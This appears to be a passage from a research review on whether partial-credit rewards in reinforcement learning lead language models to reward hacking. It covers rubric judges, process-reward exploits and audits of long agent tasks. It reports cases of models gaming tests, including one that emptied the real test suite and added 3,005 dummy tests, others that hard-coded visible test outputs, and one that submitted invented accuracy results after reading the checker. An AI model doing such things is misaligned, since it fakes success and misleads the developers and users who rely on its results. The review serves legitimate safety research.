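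Across all four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 cases in which the judge had wrongly given credit. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. For instance, if a criterion requires a diagnosis and a reason for it, the judge might give full credit for the diagnosis alone. The model then has no incentive to learn the second part, so such mistakes encourage settling. Grouping criteria may also achieve little with a weak judge for this reason.

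The judge made more mistakes as training went on, but the mix of mistakes hardly changed. This is mild evidence against partial credit building up larger exploits, since later exploits should look different from earlier ones if it were. But the categories describe the judge's errors, and a new strategy by the model could cause the same kind of error.

*MetaRubric* (2026) describes a related problem, "Vacuous Credit", in which a judge gives points for a generic statement where the rubric asks for specific information or a specific action. Under GRPO, the vague answer's advantage can then equal or exceed that of an answer that does what the rubric asks.

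A one-sided rubric leaves the problem in place even with a better judge. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined, 90.2% of the weight was for including something and only 8.6% for avoiding errors or unwanted content. After medical training with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts when it did not.

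None of these studies varied only the number of criteria and measured how often the model exploited them. The nearest evidence on timing comes from Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO in eight settings, each of which added 0.5 to a rubric reward whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as certain words, a particular format or self-praise. Reward hacking occurred in six of them, beginning between updates 68 and 478.

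They attribute the timing to how often the feature appeared in good answers during the first 60 updates, which they measured with an odds ratio. The ratio is above 1 if the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones.

| Training data | Odds ratio | Start of reward hacking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction following | 1.09 | update 116 |
| Instruction following | 0.86 | update 301 |
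| Instruction following | 0.53 | update 478 |
| Health questions | 1.02 | update 68 |
| Health questions | 0.91 | update 91 |
| Health questions | 0.57 | update 460 |

This supports the theory section's point that a model learns the start of an exploit more easily when it can add the exploit to honest work. But there were only six runs, and the features also differed in other ways, such as how often the model produced them by chance. The experiments also involved only single features, so they test how quickly a model finds one rewarded part, not whether it then finds the next.

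One countermeasure is to change the rubric constantly. *Rubric Dropout*, as described in *RubricArmor* (2026), removes a random subset of the criteria at every update, so the model doesn't keep optimising the same rubric. But if the weights are equal and the number of removed criteria is fixed, each criterion still contributes the same amount to the reward on average. Easy points therefore remain just as easy to earn, and any benefit has to come from the variation itself.

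### A hidden reward for one word

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a report from an AI company, describes a cheap way to study how a rewarded feature spreads. A small model, Llama 3.2 1B, wrote short texts, and its reward was

(1 − w) × visible score + w × hidden score.

In most experiments, the visible score measured how well the text followed instructions such as "exactly five sentences" and "no commas". The hidden score was 1 if the text contained an arbitrary word and 0 otherwise, and the prompt never mentioned that word. Each run lasted 100 updates with a batch size of 128.

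In the first experiment, the model wrote a story about an ancient forest with no further instructions, and Prime Intellect varied the hidden word.

| Hidden word | Share of stories with the word before training | Updates until the share reached half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at the end) |

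Rare words took longer, but even "Tuesday" appeared in close to half of the stories by the end of the run. At its starting rate, the word would appear about once every five updates, similar to the starting rate of the coding exploit in the previous section. The percentages are all multiples of 1/640, so the starting rate for "Tuesday" may come from a single story.

Next, Prime Intellect fixed the hidden word as "silver", returned to the tasks with instructions and varied how the visible score combined the checks.

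| Visible score | How it behaved | Updates until half of the texts contained "silver" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 only if the text passes every check | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check | 1 from the start | 47 |
| 1 if the text passes any check | 1 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The model learned the exploit fastest when the visible reward was pass/fail and out of reach, and more slowly when it received partial credit for the visible task. A simple reading of the claim would predict the opposite. But the hidden word had its own reward, so the model did not need partial credit from the visible task to find it. The two rewards compete when the visible scores vary, but when every text fails the visible task, only the hidden word makes one text's reward differ from another's.

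Prime Intellect saw the same effect after adding a rule against the letter "v", which also rules out "silver". The rule made the visible score harder to raise, and the model learned to write "silver" sooner. Instructions in the prompt could also make the exploit take off sooner. When the 1B model was told not to write about metals, the exploit took off at update 41 instead of 64, and for a 3B model it took off at 53 instead of 66. Telling the models that they could optimise for any scoring pattern had mixed results. The exploit took off at update 51 in the 1B model but did not take off within 100 updates in the 3B model.

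I would give little weight to differences of a few updates, because two apparently similar runs differed by six. The run with the average of all checks took 58 updates, and the run with no extra instruction took 64.

Writing one word is a single step, so these experiments do not show a larger exploit developing from smaller parts. They do suggest how rewarding one part may change other behaviour. In the "Tuesday" run, nine other words that Prime Intellect tracked each rose or fell in frequency by more than five percentage points, because the model moved towards a different kind of story in which "Tuesday" fitted. "Copper" fitted the original stories and caused almost no such change. If one of the changes in the "Tuesday" run had been useful for a second exploit, the first reward would have helped the model find it.

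### Needless, split and merged steps

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave an early warning about process rewards in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with PPO. A correct final answer earned a reward of 5, and a second model added a score of up to 1 for every step.

The model learned to write many correct but needless steps, such as one that was just the word "Solve" and scored 0.93. Later steps shrank to a single word or an emoji. One solution scored 146.42 in total, far more than a correct answer was worth. After one pass through the training data, the model solved 11.2% of problems on the MATH benchmark, compared with 24.9% before training and 30.6% after training on correct answers alone.

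Gao and colleagues tried two fixes, Clip and Delta. Clip subtracts a threshold from each step's score and sets any positive result to zero, so a step can lower the reward but never raise it. Delta replaces each step's score with the difference between that score and the next one, and drops the score of the last step. The sum telescopes, as in potential-based shaping, leaving only the first step's score. From any later step onwards, the total reward is that step's score plus the reward for the final answer, so padding the solution doesn't increase this total.

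The two repairs removed the exploit, but accuracy was 31.4%, only 0.9 percentage points higher than with rewards for correct answers alone. This is little evidence that step scores were useful in this setting.

Later work found that averaging the step scores leads to other exploits. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and a reward model that judged each step and then gave a yes or no verdict on the whole solution. The reward model had no access to the correct answer.

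| Reward | What the model learned to do |
| --- | --- |
| Verdict only, without format rules | Append an unrelated problem that it could solve |
| 0.4 × share of correct steps + 0.6 × verdict | Split simple steps into many smaller ones |
| Verdict combined with step scores divided by the number of steps | Put the whole solution into one step |

The first exploit was the most damaging, and it did not depend on partial credit. The reward model gave only a pass/fail verdict, but it judged the appended problem instead of the real one. With two of the three reward models that Rahman and colleagues tested, the training reward reached 1 within 50 to 100 updates, and accuracy on test problems fell to nearly zero. They prevented the exploit by allowing only one answer and no text after it. With those rules, training with their best reward model gave an average accuracy of 41.1% on three benchmarks,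 compared with 38% for training with the true answers.

The second exploit grew gradually. For one problem, the solution lengthened from 19 steps at update 80 to 39 steps at update 270. If one step is wrong, the added steps raise the step part of the reward from 0.4 × 18/19 = 0.379 to 0.4 × 38/39 = 0.390. The gain is tiny, but GRPO enlarges it when every solution in a group gets the same verdict.

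Each split earns reward by itself and no split depends on another, so this is not a multi-step exploit in Farquhar and colleagues' sense. But in another run with a different formula, where the number of steps also grew, Rahman and colleagues found that the reward model worked poorly on long solutions and marked few of their steps as wrong. A model that first splits its steps for a small reward could later make more errors without being penalized, so the splitting resembles a setup step. Of the rubric and step-score experiments here, this is the closest to partial credit preparing a larger exploit, but Rahman and colleagues did not test whether the model went on to take advantage of it.

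The third exploit went in the opposite direction, merging all the steps of a solution into one. Each correct step in a ten-step solution scored 0.1, while the only step in a one-step solution scored 1. The algorithm compared steps across all the solutions to a problem, so the single step's score was high by comparison. Merging is a simple change that earns the full step reward at once, and the model doesn't have to learn a smaller exploit first.

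### Step scores only for correct answers

The main repair is to add the step scores only when the final answer is correct. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, did this for programs, with a reward model that scored the reasoning before the code between 0 and 1. Apart from a reward for correct formatting, their reward is

C + C × reasoning score,

where C is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. They compared this with two looser formulas, one that always adds the reasoning score and one that first multiplies it by the pass rate. The example below uses made-up scores.

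| Program | Reasoning score | Always added | Multiplied by pass rate | Only if all tests pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passes 8 of 10 tests | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Passes 8 of 10 tests | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Passes all tests | 0.2 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Passes all tests | 0.9 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.90 |

A program that passes every test gets the highest reward under all three formulas. But when every program in a group fails, the looser formulas train the model to write reasoning that the reward model scores highly, whether or not it leads to working code.

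Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with each formula for 500 updates. When they always added the reasoning score, it rose to almost 1 within 50 updates while coding performance stagnated. This formula did worst on LiveCodeBench, and multiplying by the pass rate also did worse than the strict condition. In their main experiment, the strict condition raised the average score on several coding benchmarks from 50.4% to 58.5%, while training without a reasoning score raised it to 54.9%.

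The condition also removes the main benefit of partial credit, because the model again learns nothing when every attempt fails. The reasoning score distinguishes only among attempts that succeed. A half-finished exploit also gets no reward, so the condition protects against multi-step exploits about as well as a pass/fail reward does.

The conditional reasoning score does not help when the exploit also passes the final check. Suppose that in a group of 16 programs, seven fail, eight pass honestly with a reasoning score of 0.5, and one passes by replacing the tests but has a persuasive explanation that scores 0.9. Under a pass/fail reward, all nine passing programs get an advantage of 0.88. With the conditional reasoning score, the program that replaced the tests gets 1.34 and each honest program gets 0.82, so training reinforces the exploit more strongly than each honest solution.

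A good reward model might instead detect the cheat and give its reasoning a low score, which would reverse the result. But the final check can't assess the reasoning, and Fan and colleagues note that programs with flawed reasoning sometimes pass their tests. In the appended-problem case, the verdict itself was wrong, so all the step scores would still have counted if they had been conditional on it. The fix therefore needs a final check that the model being trained can't influence, such as hidden tests that its code can neither read nor replace.

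## Reports from model developers and audits of long agent tasks

Even with hidden tests, a developer has to decide how much reward to give a partly correct program. Several developers have published their choice, and some have explained it.

### Developers who reward only full success

Together AI built the 14-billion-parameter coding model DeepCoder with a group called Agentica. The company avoids partial rewards, such as K/N for a program that passes K of N tests. DeepCoder earned a reward only if its program passed every sampled test within a time limit. According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, the company chose this strict reward to keep the model from printing memorised answers to public tests or handling only simple edge cases.

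VentureBeat gives no figures for either trick, but Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues saw the first one when they gave credit for passing only the public tests. Both tricks are good reasons to expect settling under partial credit, but because each takes a single step, they provide little evidence about longer exploits.

A strict reward depends heavily on good tests. In early experiments for DeepCoder, Luo, Tan and colleagues found that some coding datasets had flawed or missing tests, which gave misleading rewards and destabilised training. They kept only problems with an official solution that passes all the tests. Suppose an unfiltered problem has ten tests and one expects a wrong answer. A correct program fails that test and earns nothing, while a program that hard-codes the wrong answer for that test earns 1. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, reports much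 higher rates of hacking on ambiguous problems, including some whose tests contradict the problem statement.

A pass-rate reward narrows the gap between these two programs to 0.1, but this helps only if the training algorithm preserves the reward's scale, and GRPO does not.

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter agent with a pass/fail reward on about 4,500 real software problems. The agent used commands to search, edit and run code over many turns. It earned 1 if its final code passed a selected sample of tests within five minutes and 0 otherwise. Together AI chose this reward "to keep things simple", not because of reward hacking.

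In 200 updates, the agent's success rate on a standard benchmark of software repairs rose from 23% to 42%. Together AI also gives examples of habits the agent picked up, such as writing scripts to test edge cases and running the project's existing tests to check that a repair had not broken anything. No separate reward encouraged these habits. The examples are anecdotal, but they suggest that a pass/fail reward can teach useful intermediate steps when the agent already succeeds fairly often. An agent might also begin to cheat on a project's tests by searching for them, so training could make the first step of an exploit common without giving partial credit for it.

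The pass/fail reward also reinforced useless steps. An agent would sometimes fix the problem in its first ten steps without realising it, then make random changes to other files until it ran out of time. The tests still passed, so training reinforced the random changes too, and as these useless steps accumulated, training could collapse. Together AI left out of the update any rollout that hit a limit on time, steps or context length, so that only an agent that deliberately submitted its work could earn a reward. This prevented or delayed the collapse, but training could still reinforce a setup step in a rollout that the agent submitted.

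Together AI also tried two other collections of software tasks and saw limited improvement. On many tasks, none of the agent's attempts succeeded. Together AI credits the better results of its main collection to a range of difficulty that let the agent move on to harder problems over time. Earlier sections described agents learning exploits in stages in the same way.

### Developers who reward partial success

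Xiaomi used a graded reward to address the same lack of successes. *MiMo* (2025), Xiaomi's report on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, notes that a model might never earn a pass/fail reward on difficult programming problems. The company based its graded reward on the scoring of the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest that gives points for subtasks.

To build the reward, Xiaomi had several models attempt each problem and calculated how often their programs passed each test. It then sorted the tests into difficulty levels, each worth part of the total score. Under the strict scheme, a program earns a level's points only if it passes every test in that level and in all easier ones. Under the soft scheme, a program earns an equal share of a level's points for each test it passes in that level.

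The two schemes give quite different rewards for a partial exploit. Suppose a problem has four easy, four medium and four hard tests, and each level is worth a third of the reward.

| Program | Easy, medium and hard tests passed | Pass/fail | Strict | Soft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct method, too slow for the hard tests | 4, 4, 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Fast method with a small bug | 4, 3, 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
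| Always prints the same answer | 2, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

The constant answer earns nothing under the strict scheme because it doesn't pass a whole level. The strict scheme also ranks the slow program above the buggy one, while the soft scheme does the reverse. In the theory section's terms, the strict scheme credits steps in order and the soft scheme credits each step independently. The soft scheme should therefore make the first parts of any behaviour, honest or not, easier to learn.

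Xiaomi was also concerned about reward hacking, but its stated precautions applied to mathematics problems. It removed proof-based and multiple-choice problems from the training data and, unlike some other developers, did not rewrite the remaining ones to have whole-number answers.

DeepCoder's and MiMo's reasons are compatible. DeepCoder's developers worried about what a model learns from a partly correct program, while MiMo's worried about problems for which the model has no correct program to learn from. Which concern matters more depends on how often the model succeeds at the start. On ordinary coding problems, the comparison by Li and colleagues and Mistral's trial of a proportional reward both suggest that partial credit helps little.

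Researchers were still using both kinds of reward in 2026. *RefineRL* (2026), a study of competitive programming, calls the pass/fail reward the standard one for code but proposes a graded alternative:

reward = (number of tests passed before the first failure / total number of tests)²

With ten tests, the first is worth 0.01 and the last is worth 0.19. The square is meant to reduce the reward for easy early gains. A program earns nothing for hard-coding the seventh test if it fails the second. However, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can undo the effect of the square when every program in a group scores low.

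*Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (October 2026) uses the plain proportion of tests passed as its reward, with a penalty for programs that crash, time out or contain a syntax error. It samples four programs per problem, and up to eight if the first four all earn the same reward. Both are small research projects and poor evidence about the rewards used for the largest commercial models. Developers have mostly not disclosed those rewards.

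### Exploit attempts in tasks that last for hours

Audits of commercial models can at least show whether capable agents attempt long exploits. The largest such audit covered here is in *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 20 software projects, such as rewriting a large program in another language or building a working copy of a chat service. Desai and colleagues estimate that an expert would need 40 to 400 hours for each project. The agents had 2 to 10 hours. The study tested 13 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. Each combination attempted every project five times, for a total of 1,300 attempts.

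The grading is essentially all-or-nothing. A rewritten program must pass every test, and submissions for some user-facing products must also satisfy a second agent that tries out the interface. One task scales the reward with the program's speed, but only if the program is correct. Any submission that triggers one of the separate checks for cheating gets zero.

Desai and colleagues then had a language model read the record of each attempt and rate how suspicious it was.

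| Result of the audit | Attempts | Share | Tasks affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Took at least one step towards an exploit | 179 | 13.8% | 15 of 20 |
| Submitted work that contained an exploit | 132 | 10.2% | 10 of 20 |
| Earned a reward through an exploit | 0 | 0% | 0 of 20 |

The first two rows are lower bounds because the audit can miss exploits that leave no trace in the record, such as quietly fitting a program to the visible tests.

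Several exploit attempts took 30 to 40 steps or more. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro's task was to rewrite Kubernetes, a large system for managing servers. After about 25 steps, it concluded that the task was infeasible and planned to interfere with the tests instead. A submission needed at least 3,000 passing tests and no failing ones. The agent arranged for the grading process to empty the real tests and add 3,005 dummy ones. An integrity check caught the exploit.

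Both parts were necessary under this rule, because emptying the real tests alone would leave too few passes, and adding dummy tests alone would leave the real failures in place. A reward based on the fraction of tests passed would be easier to exploit in stages. If an unfinished program passes 360 of 3,600 real tests (10%) and the grader counts every test it runs, adding the 3,005 dummy tests raises the fraction to 51%, and then removing the real tests raises it to 100%. The number of steps in the record still overstates how hard the exploit is to find, since the agent may have used many of them to read files and try things out.

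Other agents turned to an exploit only after a lot of legitimate work. Gemini 3.5 Flash was about 1,500 steps into another task when, instead of writing a real validity check, it wrote code that recognised the visible test cases. GPT-5.5 worked on a compiler for about 500 steps, then gave up on some features and hand-wrote outputs to match the visible tests. On the same compiler task, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 778 of 780 visible tests. Its attempt was classified as stopping too early, not as reward hacking, but it received the same reward of zero as GPT-5.5's exploit.

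### Whether training could reinforce a failed exploit

Desai and colleagues only tested the models, so these rewards did not change them. If a developer trained a model on similar tasks, it would matter that honest failures and detected exploits receive the same reward.

They also calculated partial scores, mostly the fraction of tests passed, to show how far failed attempts got. They warn that an exploit with a final reward of zero can still have a high partial score, because it may satisfy or game the tests that do not look for cheating. The example below assumes a group of 16 failed attempts trained with GRPO, in which fifteen honest attempts have a partial score of 0.4 and one detected exploit has 0.9.

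| Training reward | Advantage of each honest attempt | Advantage of the exploit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass/fail, zero if caught | 0 | 0 |
| Partial score, ignoring the cheating check | −0.26 | +3.9 |
| Partial score, zero if caught | +0.26 | −3.9 |
| Pass/fail, −1 if caught | +0.26 | −3.9 |

The pass/fail reward neither reinforces nor discourages the failed exploit. If four honest attempts out of sixteen had succeeded, every failure would get an advantage of −0.58, whether or not it involved cheating. To reward the exploit less than an honest failure, the developer has to penalise it or give honest failures some credit. Partial credit can therefore help prevent exploits if a reliable check withholds it from detected ones. But if the developer trains on the partial score alone, the same group of attempts strongly reinforces the failed exploit.

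Even under pass/fail rewards, training could reinforce the beginning of an exploit that the agent later abandons. For example, an agent might inspect the grading process for weaknesses, find none and then solve the task honestly. Its reward would make the whole rollout more likely, including the inspection. This would happen more often if learning about the grading also helped the agent solve the task honestly.

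The audit can't show whether partial credit made the models attempt exploits in the first place. GPT-5.5 submitted an exploit in 26% of its attempts, compared with 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7, but the two models differ in far more than their rewards. The software around a model also matters. In a smaller analysis of failed attempts, reward hacking accounted for 57% of GPT-5.5's failures in one setup and 24% in another. Models may use exploits partly because they take fewer tokens, since attempts with exploits used only 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest attempts at the same task.

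### Two models with the same pretraining

Thaman (2026) removed some of these differences in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* by testing DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which have the same architecture and pretraining. After pretraining, DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero only with reinforcement learning. The benchmark's tasks include processing data, searching logs and speeding up programs, and each task has an honest solution and opportunities for shortcuts.

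DeepSeek-V3 used an exploit in 0.6% of runs (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero did so in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). The gap was between 11 and 16 percentage points in each of the four task families. In one run, R1-Zero had to train a small model and report its accuracy. It read the program that checked submissions, worked out that the program never opened the trained model, and submitted invented results with an empty model file. Reading the checker was a setup step because it earned no reward by itself but let the agent learn what cheating the checker would miss.

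This comparison is poor evidence for the claim about partial credit because of the reward used to train R1-Zero. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the reward for mathematics, coding and logic problems was an equally weighted sum of an accuracy reward and a formatting reward. For code, the accuracy reward came from running the program on a fixed set of tests. *MiMo* says that DeepSeek-R1's reward for code was given only when the program passed every test. If that is also true of R1-Zero, its only partial credit was for formatting, which is not a step in any of the exploits that Thaman describes. The higher rate would then be an example of reinforcement learning without graded test rewards making a model more inclined to exploit tasks.

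Even that conclusion is uncertain. Thaman calls the comparison observational because the two models differ in all of their post-training, not only in whether they had reinforcement learning. Among models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, those with more reinforcement learning for reasoning also have higher rates, but the models may differ in ability and training data too.

Longer tasks also had higher exploit rates. Thaman linked up to seven steps into chains, with each step depending on the results of earlier ones, and the rate rose sharply at a length of five. Some increase would be expected even if the agent were no more inclined to cheat, because a longer chain gives it more opportunities. An independent 2% chance of using an exploit at each step would give a 9.6% chance over five steps. Thaman attributes the sharp rise to the fifth step being the first whose result the agent cannot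 check for itself. Chain length in this benchmark measures the length of the task, not of the exploit. In another example, OpenAI's o3 needed only two commands to copy the answer from a file it was not meant to use, while the honest solution took about eight.

Making the honest solution harder, while keeping the same opportunities for exploits, also raised R1-Zero's exploit rate from 13.9% to 22.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0% to 1.8%. A model's exploit rate is therefore not determined solely by how its developer rewarded it.

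Recorded attempts could provide more direct evidence about partial credit than further comparisons of finished models. Desai and colleagues have released theirs, so researchers could replay the long exploits and calculate the partial score after every step. If the score rose early in an exploit, partial credit would have rewarded its first steps. If the score stayed flat until the last step, partial credit based on the same tests would have helped the model no more than a pass/fail reward.
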